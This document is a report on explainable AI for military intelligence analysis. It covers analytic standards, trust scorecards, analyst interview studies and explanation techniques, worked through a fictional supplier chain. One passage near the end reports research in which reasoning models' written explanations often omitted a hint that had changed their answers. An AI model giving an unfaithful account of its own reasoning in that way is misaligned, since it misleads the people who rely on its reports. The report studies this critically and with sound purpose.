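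A busy commander who reads only the first two sentences will still learn that a claim first stated as fact is more likely false than true. The word "unlikely" may make the case sound too weak, since a 30 per cent chance of finding a missile supplier is well worth investigating, but the sentences on implications and indicators help with this.

Software could draft most of the longer version from a good database, but not the assumption about the unit in the call, because no report states it. A tool that only assembles reported links would leave that assumption out, and the chain would still look complete.

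### A scorecard for AI systems

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the nine standards into a checklist for software, with each standard scored from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). For example, a summariser scores well on separating evidence from conclusions if it states how many reports it used and links to them. It scores poorly on considering alternatives if it offers only one summary of thin or noisy data.

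They illustrated the scorecard with three systems. ACT, which matches chat messages to objects moving in video, got 3 for sourcing and 0 for alternatives. They considered the 0 acceptable because the tool works in real time and users have little time to compare options. A tool for combining structured reports with chat also scored poorly on alternatives, and they thought this might prevent its deployment for some users. WATCHMAN, a platform that searches documents, social media and other sources, got 3 on seven standards and 2 on the other two.

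These scores are illustrative and don't come from tests, and some of the reasons for them are weak. WATCHMAN got full marks for alternatives because it provides its "top 20 assessments", but a ranked list doesn't show which evidence would rule any of them out. ACT got 3 for accuracy because users could check its results by eye, which makes errors easier to find but doesn't measure how often they occur.

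*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested the scorecard with people who do this kind of work. Blasch and Sung were among the co-authors, so the test was not fully independent. The team built two systems, each with one version designed to score high and another designed to score low, and randomly assigned participants to one version.

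Facewise compared two photographs and gave a recommendation on whether they showed the same person. The high version added features such as the AI's confidence and a page of details. The researchers recruited 152 US airport security officers and analysed results from 146. READIT summarised and sorted documents. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security had about an hour with it to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. The high version gave them the original documents, clusters of related topics and clickable timelines. The material included false trails to other plausible causes.

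| Measure | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| Scorecard total, from 9 to 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, on one of two questionnaires | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 for the report | 3.33 for the report |

Users gave the high versions better ratings, as the designers intended. They also trusted those versions more, although for READIT the difference in the table was not statistically significant. Performance did not differ significantly on either system. Officers using the high version of Facewise took about two seconds longer per decision, and analysts using the high version of READIT wrote slightly worse reports on average.

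The READIT study had 23 participants, too few to show that original documents are useless. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one. The Facewise result is firmer. The program was right in more than 95 per cent of the easy cases and about 60 per cent of the hard ones, and the test was split evenly between them. An officer who accepted every recommendation would therefore have scored about as well as the officers did with either version.

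Salehi and colleagues also found that people who rated a system higher on the scorecard tended to trust it more. This supports the scorecard as a measure of how trustworthy a system seems, but the same people gave both answers in the same session. If users trust a tool more and perform no better with it, the extra features may encourage automation bias. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a later paper on designing systems with the scorecard, also reports that such designs can improve users' perceptions without guaranteeing better results. A buyer could reasonably use the scorecard to find missing features, but would need a separate test of how many errors users catch.

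### Standards for fast military work

Duffield, a Royal Air Force officer, argues that the standards suit strategic assessments better than tactical ones. The standards were written in response to failures in work for presidents and prime ministers, where several analysts may spend weeks on a question. A deployed unit may have one analyst on shift and may plan and fly a mission within 24 hours. Duffield cites research in which reliable quality control required at least three people to rate each product, in addition to its author.

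Duffield thinks the US Air Force has adapted the rules sensibly. Its 2016 instruction on intelligence analysis tells analysts to cite sources "when feasible" and ties timeliness to the mission planning cycle. It also recognises "fusion analysis", in which an analyst quickly combines new information with existing knowledge to meet an operational need. Duffield wants armed forces to accredit analysts as well as their products, because a commander may have to depend on one person's expertise.

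The directives already allow for some of this. Directive 203 requires agencies to apply its standards in a way that suits a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. Directive 206 lets a unit send out an urgent product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. That exception is reasonable for a warning, but for a strike the sources would arrive after the attack, when only investigators could use them. Duffield also considers the standards important at every level, though with different priorities at each.

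AI weakens the case for leaving sources out. Duffield accepts that tactical analysts can omit written sourcing if they have a sound understanding of where their key information came from. An experienced analyst who has read the reports for months may well have that understanding, but one who learned about Tolin from a summary ten minutes ago doesn't, and accreditation can't supply it. Software can also attach a report's date and number to a sentence almost instantly if the database has kept them, so adding sources no longer has to take an hour of typing. Checking them still takes time. A tactical tool could at least show the date, origin and grade of the weakest source, and leave the rest for later.

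### Compliance and accuracy

An assessment can formally meet every standard and still be wrong, for instance if it correctly cites a forged customs record. Language models also make superficial compliance easier, because they can add hedges, alternatives and indicators to any conclusion on request.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether a product complies. Van Gelder (2019) questioned whether ODNI's scale for rating assessments was reliable and valid, and whether an overall score made sense. An overall score could mislead because a summary with excellent charts but no usable sources might still get a respectable score, even though the analyst couldn't check any of its links.

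Defenders of the standards can reply that Directive 203 requires the most accurate judgement possible from the information available, which may be poor, so it never guaranteed accuracy. Duffield cites the view that standards mainly "raise the floor" and are less useful for recognising excellent work. In practice, the standards are valuable because they let another person find the forged record or notice that the whole conclusion depends on one call.

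Clear likelihoods also allow agencies to check accuracy later. If analysts call 100 independent judgements "likely" on the US scale, roughly 55 to 80 should turn out to be true. If only 40 do, the analysts or their tools are overstating how likely things are, however well they cite their sources. Agencies could check AI summaries the same way if the summaries state likelihoods. This would take time and cover only the claims that someone eventually confirms or refutes.

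## What analysts say they need from an explanation

Written standards set out what an analyst must show a reader, but they don't settle what software must show the analyst. A few studies have asked analysts about their work or watched them use AI tools, and five demands recur in the results. Analysts want to:

- open the source passage behind a statement
- see what the tool left out
- see how sure the tool is, and why
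- challenge or correct a link
- repeat the result later

Analysts stated some of these needs outright. Researchers inferred others, especially the last two, from how analysts work or from what went wrong in a test.

### Whom the researchers asked

Most of the evidence is British and dates from before 2025. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with six experienced analysts in Defence Intelligence, whose subjects included cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each analyst described one memorable task from start to finish and later checked a diagram of it. Like Dorton and Harper (2022) in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, the researchers asked about real events rather than general opinions. But the interviews were about analysts' work, not AI tools, so the paper's advice on AI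 is the researchers' own.

In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, on what analysts need before they can trust machine learning. It was based on consultations with interested parties, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, which Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) wrote for CETaS, covers how to present AI results to ministers and senior officials. They spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented output from a classification program, in a scenario about election security. Dstl based its 2023 guidance on talking to intelligence experts and watching them work with old systems and new AI, but does not say how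 many experts there were.

The only recent study, Coscia and Endert's *VisPile* (2025), is American. Six professional intelligence analysts each spent an hour with a tool that combines a language model and a knowledge graph. They talked aloud as they explored 845 news reports about a kidnapping on a fictional island, and nobody scored their conclusions. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old when the paper came out, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The analysts' responses to those mistakes are more informative.

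Groups of six analysts can easily miss something important. If one analyst in five needs a feature, about a quarter of random groups of six will include nobody who needs it. Analysts may also want features that do not help them. In the READIT experiment, a version with more of the recommended features did not produce better reports.

### Opening the source passage

Four of the six British analysts described recording their judgements and caveats with an audit trail to the source reports. The other two may do the same but not have mentioned it, since they were telling a story rather than answering a checklist. Analysts want to get from a statement to the source text behind it in one step, with enough surrounding text to judge whether the source supports the statement.

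VisPile's Link button matches each sentence of the model's answer with the most similar sentence in the documents the analyst has selected, then underlines both in the same colour. Three of the six analysts used it to check facts, and one also used it to choose which documents to explore next.

The button saves a lot of searching, but the similar sentence it finds may not support the model's statement. "Tolin works with Velin Transport" would probably match the driver's sentence, which mentions both names but reports no relation between them. It might match "Tolin has never worked with Velin Transport" even better. Like any similarity search, the button also finds a match when the model has made the statement up. Analysts will usually notice this if they read the matched sentence, but they may take the coloured underlining as proof if they don't.

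### Seeing what the tool left out

During the VisPile sessions, the language model failed to give one analyst a fact that was in the dataset. The analyst could not tell whether the documents lacked the information or "the problem was in the GPT". That uncertainty matters because the next step depends on the cause:

- If the database does not contain the report, the analyst has to ask for more collection.
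- If the search missed the report, the analyst can try other words.
- If the model read the report but omitted the fact from its answer, the analyst can open the report.

A tool could help by showing, for example, that it searched 845 reports, retrieved 12 and cited 4, and by listing the 8 it retrieved but did not cite.

The same analyst used another button, Suggest, to look for an answer they knew was in the documents but the model was not providing. Suggest searches the whole collection and adds up to five documents that resemble the model's answer. It helped, but in real work an analyst often does not know there is anything to find. The button may also favour documents that support a wrong answer. If the model wrote that Tolin's part reached the 14th Brigade, Suggest would look for texts about Tolin, parts and the brigade, and might miss a report that the guidance unit burned in a warehouse.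 It would be useful to add a search for evidence against the answer.

Some omissions happen before any report reaches the database. Dstl gives the example of crime figures, which partly reflect what police officers chose to write down, because an officer who gives a verbal warning may leave no record. Dstl also warns that people who clean data without understanding its history can remove some of its meaning. A depot may look quiet in a database because nothing happened there, or because no satellite photographed it that month. Hughes and colleagues worry that AI could make this worse by repeatedly searching the same data while analysts forget about what lies outside it.

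### Knowing how sure the tool is, and why

Four of the British analysts described formal or informal ways of judging a hypothesis, such as its likelihood or the credibility of its sources. An analyst who uses AI also has to judge the tool. Hughes and colleagues say analysts should expect several measures of its performance, including error rates, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should flag that it does.

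They propose that analysts reduce these measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence" that feeds into the usual terms for likelihood and confidence. This may suit a minister with five minutes to read, but it discards too much information for the analyst. For example, if 20 of 100 shipments contain arms, one tool might flag all 20 along with 10 innocent ones, while another flags only 10, all correctly, and misses the other 10. Each tool makes 10 errors, so both are 90 per cent accurate. But an analyst deciding which shipments to look into would want the first tool because it misses none, while an analyst about to name a shipment in an assessment would want the second because it raises no false alarms.

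Measures like these describe a tool's average performance, but an analyst usually has to decide about a particular link. If a tool matches M. Tolin to Marek Tolin with a score of 0.7, the analyst can't tell from the score what to check. With the explanation "same surname and initial, no date of birth", the analyst would know to look for a date of birth.

VisPile records how many documents support each fact, and Coscia and Endert suggest that facts with more supporting documents may be more trustworthy. That is true only if the documents are independent of each other, and the Curveball reports were not.

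Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) are planning a study of how analysts use statements of uncertainty from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current chatbots. They write that it remains unclear how analysts engage with this information and how much it affects their trust.

### Challenging and correcting a link

Four of the six British analysts said colleagues helped them test a hypothesis by arguing against it, which showed whether anything was missing and how much a finding mattered. A colleague can do this only if they can see the reasoning. Hepenstal and colleagues point out that when a system gives only a result, an analyst can't tell which lines of inquiry it has explored, which could be taken further or what kind of argument it used.

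Hughes and colleagues interviewed officials who suggested that a model could argue against a draft assessment or another model's output. One official wanted agencies to put "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people would stop and question a machine's output.

Analysts need to be able to correct mistakes where others will see the correction. If someone establishes that the driver saw Milan Tolin, the mechanic, the correction has to include separating the two men in the graph, removing the path from Ostra Components to the brigade through that meeting, and warning readers of any summary that used the path. The 2019 note about the school in Minab was reportedly a correction that never reached the people who needed it. The tool should also keep the old version and the reason for the change, since the correction may be wrong.

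In VisPile, Coscia and Endert did not match different records of the same person. They mention ways to detect and correct extraction errors only as a possible future improvement to accuracy.

Checking and correcting a tool's answers takes time. According to Dstl, AI can shorten a decision from weeks or days to minutes, but analysts lose some of that gain working out why the tool gave its answer. Dstl considers this time worthwhile because it can improve the decision. Analysts also compare a tool's answers with those from other sources, which helps them learn about both the tool and the world. If they can't see how the tool reached an answer, they trust it less and work more slowly.

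### Repeating the result later

One VisPile user received inconsistent answers from the language model. Models often vary their wording, and sometimes their conclusions, from one run to the next. VisPile had a slider that controlled this variation, but Coscia and Endert suspect that its label, "temperature", confused people.

An analyst may want to repeat a result to check whether the answer is stable or to explain an old assessment. If the same question and the same 12 documents produce "Tolin supplies the brigade" in only six runs out of ten, the analyst should be suspicious. Four of the British analysts considered how new findings affected earlier assessments, and they could not do that for a summary written in March without knowing what it was based on. Running the question again in June may not help, because the agency may have added reports or replaced the model. The tool therefore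 has to save the question, settings, model version, documents and answer. VisPile displays the full text of its instructions to the model, which is part of what an analyst would need to save.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Software that merges everybody with the same surname and initial will make the same mistake every time.

### Triage and final assessment

Analysts do not need all of this at every stage. During triage, when they decide what to read first, they mainly need a brief reason for each item's rank and some assurance that the tool is not burying important reports. Before a final assessment, they need to inspect each link that the conclusion depends on. Similarly, the senior officials in the CETaS exercise were willing to let AI output trigger an investigation, but not to take high-stakes action on it alone. They also trusted AI more to identify events than to work out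 causes.

With TIDE, a British triage tool, the analyst scores some reports for interest. The software turns those scores into rules about features such as sender, place and time, then ranks the remaining reports. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes a test in which participants had to uncover a terrorist plot from more than 450 invented reports of intercepted radio traffic, most of them irrelevant. People with TIDE scored about a fifth of the reports, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, and finished 59 minutes sooner on average. Their accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 across the risk levels, compared with 0.59 to 0.74 for the others.

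The participants were mostly postgraduate students, with a few people from Dstl, so the results may not carry over to experienced analysts. TIDE also learns from its user, so someone who wrongly scores civilian radio traffic as uninteresting could train it to rank a disguised terrorist message low. A colleague could notice this if TIDE showed its rules. TIDE's designers made it lean towards false alarms because an analyst can dismiss a dull report in seconds but may never see one ranked last.

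### Novices, experts and commanders

Hepenstal and colleagues think novices need guidance towards better decisions, while experts need to be able to question the software's process and suggest alternatives. For example, a novice may benefit from a warning that the record of Tolin's directorship is three years old. An expert may want to override the software because company registers in that country are often out of date, or because this particular register is unusually reliable.

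The VisPile analysts also differed in how much they trusted the model. One expected it to find information in a large dataset better than a person could and wanted to start with its answer. Another began with distrust, taking its answers "with a grain of salt" and then reading the documents. Both approaches require an easy way to get from the model's answer to the documents.

Commanders and other decision-makers usually need less detail. One official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues thought that a report has gone wrong if readers need any skill to interpret it. In the exercise, a minority of the 16 officials asked about the system's past use, its training and its test results. These officials led the conversation, and those with less technical knowledge were left out of parts of it. One felt unable to make any decision because they knew so little about AI.

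Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered approach, with an assessment that anyone can follow, technical information available on request, and a short expert briefing before important decisions. The analyst remains responsible for evaluating the tool's error rates. They also think many assessments need only mention that AI played a part, and some need not mention it at all. One interviewee feared that detail about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. In the exercise, however, officials were much more sceptical of AI results than they usually are of other intelligence.

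The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious. The study also covered national strategy and excluded operational and tactical decisions. A brigade commander with ten minutes to decide may not be able to ask for a technical annex, so the analyst has to choose what goes into the first layer. For the Tolin assessment, that would include the unidentified man on the intercepted call, because the brigade link depends on him.

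### What analysts lose by not reading

In the interviews, analysts said they came to know a subject by reading report after report. Hepenstal and colleagues argue that this reading gives analysts a sense of what is normal, which they need for almost everything else they do, including noticing unusual events, choosing what to investigate and realising that something is missing. Software that extracts names from reports and fills a database could appear to save work but deprive analysts of that knowledge, and a new analyst might never become an expert.

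One VisPile user said the tool had "a lot of features for not reading documents" and wanted to use them. Another was pleased to get summaries and suggested questions without reading 200 documents.

Analysts also need background knowledge to judge an explanation. Someone who has read about the Harsk depot for a year may know that dozens of companies unload there, so Tolin's presence near Velin Transport's lorries means little. A newcomer who reads the same source passage may see a suspicious coincidence. Access to sources is therefore less useful to analysts who have stopped reading them regularly.

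The loss is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. An hour with VisPile or one exercise with TIDE could not show what happens to expertise over several years. Analysts can no longer read everything, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing useful AI could breach the British requirement that analysis be comprehensive. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest visual displays that help analysts build background knowledge. An agency could also ask its analysts to read ten randomly chosen reports a day, which would take half an hour at three minutes each. The random selection would include some material that the software ranks low.

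### Explaining the model or showing the sources

The studies differ on how much analysts need to know about the software. Hepenstal and colleagues want a system to explain its outputs and also reveal its processes, so that the user can check its goals and constraints. Dstl likewise wants systems to show what they are doing and how. Hughes and colleagues discuss methods for explaining models in general, but they describe a simpler need for language models, which must cite their sources accurately enough for someone to verify the information. They base this requirement on an interview with one official.

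The argument for showing analysts only the sources is that they have to defend the evidence, not the computation. UKAuthority reports that the 2022 CETaS study found that technical explanations focused too much on mathematics, and that it recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. Analysts who study how the model works have less time for the reports, and a specialist can test it once for all of them. Hughes and colleagues propose formal accreditation of AI systems, which would move part of the checking to specialists.

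However, an analyst cannot tell from the sources why a search missed a report or why the software merged two men's records. Knowing how the software works can also help the analyst find many errors at once. An analyst who learns that it treats a shared surname and initial as a match has reason to doubt every merge made on that basis, not just Tolin's.

The disagreement gets smaller once the kind of link is clear. For a link taken from a customs record, the analyst needs the record and can mostly ignore the model. For an inferred link, the analyst needs to know which facts and which rule the software used. That explanation is about the software, but it can be written in plain words about names, dates and places, without the model's internal numbers, which would help few analysts.

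Most officials in the exercise did not ask for technical detail, but all were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret. They wanted those results supported by evidence that people could read for themselves. To tell whether such evidence adds anything to the AI's result, the analyst has to know which reports the AI has already used.

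## Which kinds of explanation expose a weak link

The link in the Tolin chain that most needs checking is between the guidance unit and the 14th Brigade. It has a probability of 0.6 and depends on one intercepted call from an unidentified man. A good explanation would lead the analyst to that call and to the reason for doubting it. Many kinds of explanation would not, because researchers developed them to show how a model classified a single photograph or text, and the doubt here is mostly about a source.

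### DARPA's programme

The best-known research on the subject came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning's 2016 briefing for possible bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divided the work into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of how people understand them.

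Early AI systems reasoned with logical rules and could print every step. However, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) states that a summary of a system's inner workings was not enough for users to understand it, and that these systems coped badly with the complexity of the real world. The models that replaced them performed better but could not print such steps.

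One of the programme's intended users was an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from a big-data system, many of them false alarms, and has to decide which to report and which to pursue. DARPA wanted this analyst to get answers to questions such as "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" Analysts themselves have since asked for similar answers.

The example task is simpler than the Tolin chain. A system searches a large collection of video and images, labels one item "two trucks performing a loading activity", and explains the label. The analyst can usually spot a wrong label by looking at the item. In the Tolin case, an analyst could not tell from any single item whether the part reached the brigade.

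DARPA planned to compare people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and to measure their performance as well as their satisfaction and trust. This was a sound design. Gunning and Aha describe the programme's progress up to the first evaluations, so their article shows what DARPA wanted but not whether the explanations worked.

### Layered explanations

An engineer and an analyst need different explanations of the same result. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) proposed packing several into one object, from which each user takes what they need. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, applied this idea to military intelligence. The object has three layers:

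- Traceability connects the explanation to what happened inside the model, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that affected the result most.
- Justification gives reasons that a user can read, and ties them to the trace.
- Assurance gives the user grounds to expect that the system behaves properly in general, for example by showing that it does not confuse two similar things.

Connecting the justification to the trace is the most valuable part of the design. Without that connection, the readable reasons could be plausible but unrelated to how the model reached its result.

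In one example, software that monitors a marketplace through security cameras detects what looks like violence. Nearby audio sensors have picked up rhythmic chanting, which suggests a harmless local dance. The trace would mark the movements and sounds that mattered, the justification would explain why they point to a dance, and the assurance would show that the system had considered both harmless and aggressive behaviour. In the original scenario, recognising the dance required an experienced person with local knowledge.

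In the Tolin chain, the three layers would help most with the photograph of the missile part. The trace could highlight the connector and the mounting holes, the justification could state that both match a known guidance unit, and the assurance could report how often the software makes the same match with civilian parts. The layers would help much less with the brigade link, where the software only had to extract a sentence from a transcript. All three could be correct without the analyst learning that nobody has identified the speaker. Preece and colleagues illustrated the design with scenarios but did not test it on users.

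### Feature weights

A feature weight measures how much one part of the input contributed to a result. A popular method called LIME changes the input many times, for instance by deleting words, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple model to these results and reports that model's weights.

Suppose a program scores Tolin's connection to the brigade at 0.80. It starts at 0.10 and adds 0.05 for the directorship, 0.10 for the customs record, 0.20 for the photograph and 0.35 for the intercepted call. The analyst can see that the call adds the most to the score and may open it first.

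However, the weight measures the call's influence, not its quality. Unless the program took account of who was speaking, the weight would be the same whether the speaker was the brigade's supply officer or someone repeating gossip. A hurried analyst could easily take 0.35 to mean that the call is the best evidence, when it is the weakest.

LIME's weights also only approximate what the original model did. A model simple enough to read directly avoids this problem, but it may not help its users much. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites two studies in which such a model made no significant difference to people's decisions.

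### A path with provenance on every link

A tool can also display the path from Tolin to the brigade, with the source and date of each link. The last link would carry a note such as "one intercepted call, speaker unidentified, no other source". The analyst can then see which link is weak and why, even if nobody has calculated the figure of 0.6.

This works only if the database stored the details. Daga, Tamma and Payne (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum*, found that graphs record provenance in very different ways. Some have a single field that names a source, while others use PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording which people and processes produced an item. With a single field, the analyst might see only "Intercept 4". A fuller record could include who transcribed and translated the call and whether a person or a program extracted the link.

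Daga and colleagues also found that adapting one community's graph for another is expensive and error-prone. A path that crosses two allies' databases might therefore have full provenance on two links and almost none on the others. The well-documented links would then look stronger, though the only difference might be how the two allies keep records.

The tool may also hold the decisive evidence but leave it out of the explanation. In their audit, Nasir and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a finding holds given everything in the graph, then given the evidence formally attached to it, and then given only what the user receives. After they repaired the two explanations that had left out trading volumes, all 21 passed.

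They also applied the audit to hospital waiting times in England. Of 532 providers with data, 91 met the target and 441 did not. One more had no data, and the system listed it as unavailable instead of counting it as zero. An intelligence tool should also label missing dates. If nobody recorded when Tolin became a director, the path should show "date unknown", because an analyst may not notice a blank.

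Even a complete display of the path would leave out the unstated assumption that the guidance unit in the call contained Tolin's part.

### Contrastive answers

A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why the 14th Brigade and not the 9th?" *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, lists "why-not" and "what-if" among the standard types of question that explanations address.

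The comparison removes any evidence that fits both answers equally well, which here leaves only the call. Suppose the two brigades were equally likely before the call, and such a call is four times as likely if the unit went to the 14th as if it went to the 9th. The odds are then 4 to 1 for the 14th, or 80 per cent, based entirely on what an unidentified man said. If he was repeating a rumour, the call might be only 1.2 times as likely, and the probability would fall to 55 per cent.

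This comparison exposes the weak link clearly, but a different one would expose a different link. If the analyst asks "Why a missile unit and not a civilian machine?", the photograph matters too. If the analyst compares the 14th with a brigade that has no missiles, the answer will make the case for the 14th look strong without testing it. Either the analyst or the tool has to supply a good alternative.

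The tool also has to present the evidence for both answers. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help people, but that drawing the path to only one would not help much, because people would still have to work out the other two. They did not test this. An analyst who sees only the case for the 14th Brigade is in much the same position as someone shown only one path.

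### Argument maps and CISpaces

An argument map shows claims as boxes, and lines between them show which claims support or contradict each other. CISpaces, a research tool that Toniolo and colleagues built with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Ministry of Defence, adds software that generates questions about the map and works out which claims can be accepted together.

The team designed it with analysts. In a three-hour discussion, five experienced analysts from an international agency ranked saving time far ahead of their other requirements for new tools. Two American analysts then helped write a test scenario in which people and livestock fall ill around the fictional city of Kish and a water pumping station explodes.

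The map uses argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of reasoning. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is plausibly true if an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Each scheme comes with critical questions. For expert opinion, these are whether the source is credible, whether the claim is within their field and whether other experts agree. For causes, they include whether the cause came before the effect and whether something else could have produced it. Another scheme connects a person to an act because they had some property the act required, and its critical question is who else had that property.

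When an analyst selects a critical question, CISpaces adds the unfavourable answer to the map as an objection. The conclusion then counts as unsupported until the analyst can answer the objection. This puts the burden of proof on the claim, whereas most software presents its results as correct until someone challenges them.

The software then looks for sets of claims that do not contradict each other and can answer every objection from outside the set. It makes each set as large as possible and presents it as one hypothesis. In the Kish scenario, it finds three:

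- Gas caused the explosion, and contaminated water made people ill.
- A bomb caused the explosion, and contaminated water made people ill.
- A bomb caused the explosion and also released something that made people ill.

Each claim also has a provenance record. The claim that emergency crews may be using local water traces back to a year-old report. Once the analyst adds the report's age as an objection, the contaminated-water explanation loses its support. The second hypothesis disappears, and the first no longer explains the illness. The example shows how one old report can affect conclusions several steps away.

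In the Tolin chain, an analyst would support the brigade link with a scheme for testimony and ask whether the speaker was in a position to know. Nobody knows who the speaker is, so the question has no answer and everything that depends on the link turns red, which would make the weak link hard to miss. However, CISpaces marks claims only as supported, unsupported or undecided, and does not show degrees of support. A link with a probability of 0.9 would look just as bad as one of 0.6 if each had one unanswered question. The analyst also has to think of the question and build most of the map by hand.

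#### What the evaluation measured

Six other expert analysts, from Britain and the United States, watched a ten-minute video about CISpaces and answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open ones. The median answer to most of the multiple-choice questions was above neutral. The analysts agreed that the tool might make analyses more robust and help them choose between hypotheses, but were less positive about whether it would save time. They generally said they would use it if they had access.

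The evaluation did not measure accuracy, and the analysts did not solve a case with the tool. The closest question was whether CISpaces might improve their confidence in the accuracy of their analyses, which could rise without any gain in accuracy. The paper's abstract says its methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis", but the evidence shows only that six analysts liked what they saw.

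Toniolo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find out what made analysts want to use the tool. The model accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their intentions and over 99 per cent of the variation in how useful they found it. With only six people, figures this high probably mean that the model had too little data. Some of its results were also odd, for example that analysts who found the tool easier to use thought it less useful. Toniolo and colleagues call these findings tentative.

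### Removing a link

Another way to explain a conclusion is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether the conclusion still holds. A Charles River Analytics team in DARPA's programme did something similar with neural networks. It systematically added and removed concepts, observed how the network's results changed, and built a causal model from the findings.

Removing any of the four links in the Tolin chain breaks the only path to the brigade, so the removal test gives the same result for the directorship link (probability 0.9) as for the brigade link (0.6). The test shows which links the conclusion depends on but not which are doubtful, so the analyst also needs to see the support for each link.

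The test is more informative when there are several paths. Suppose Tolin has a second company with a separate, equally strong path to a guidance unit, and the same intercepted call connects both units to the brigade. The first three links of each path have a probability of about 0.50 of all holding. The probability that at least one path reaches a guidance unit is then 0.75, and multiplying by 0.6 for the call gives 0.45 for the whole conclusion. If the analyst removes Ostra's customs record, the other path remains and the probability falls to 0.30. If the analyst removes the call, neither path reaches the brigade. Both paths depend on the same man, so they support each other less than they seemed to.

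The tool should test a judgement by removing whole sources as well as single links. Removing one of Curveball's almost 100 reports would have changed nothing, so the judgement would have looked very robust, even though removing all of them would have taken away nearly all its support.

An analyst can run the same test on a summary by a language model. If the statement that Tolin supplies the brigade appears in nine out of ten runs with the call among the model's documents, and in eight out of ten without it, the call probably had little to do with the statement, even if the summary cites it. The test takes a lot of computing. With 12 documents and ten runs for each removal, it needs 120 runs, and removing every possible pair takes another 660.

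### A language model's account of its own reasoning

The easiest way for an analyst to get an explanation is to ask a chatbot for one. If a good model has the transcript among its documents, its answer may well be that the call is the weakest evidence because the speaker is unidentified. That would be useful, and the analyst could check it in a minute.

The reply is new text, though, and may not accurately explain what produced the original answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

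Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The figures also apply only to hints, so they do not measure how often models explain themselves honestly in general. But a leading question such as "How does Marek Tolin supply the 14th Brigade?" is also a hint, and a model influenced by it might list the customs record and the call as its reasons without mentioning the question.

Connecting a model to a knowledge graph does not guarantee that its explanations will expose a weak link. Nasir and colleagues cite a test in which removing the graph left the wording of the answers about as accurate but eliminated the traceable evidence. A buyer who compared only the answers would not have noticed that the evidence was missing.

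Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than people think when someone has to make a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. Such a justification is unfaithful, but it is still useful if others can check it. By this argument, it does not matter whether the call influenced the model, as long as the analyst can open the transcript and judge it.

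An analyst can check a sourced link against its source, but has to rely on the software's stated reasons for an inferred link. Those reasons therefore need to be faithful, meaning that they match what the software actually used to make the link. Faithful reasons also help the analyst predict the tool's next mistake. If the software merged the records of two people named Tolin because they share an initial, but gives a shared address as the reason, the analyst will look for the wrong error in other merges.

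### Do explanations improve decisions?

Bansal and colleagues ran one of the most careful experiments on this, published as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Most earlier studies had used an AI that was much better than the people it advised. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI and its explanations 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. The explanations seemed to help, but people would have done better on average by copying the AI.

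Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Paid online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked without the AI, some saw its answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

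With the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. Adding an explanation made no significant difference, at 88 per cent. The results for books and logic questions were similar.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the average combined better accuracy when the AI was right with worse accuracy when it was wrong. With beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation did worse when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious.

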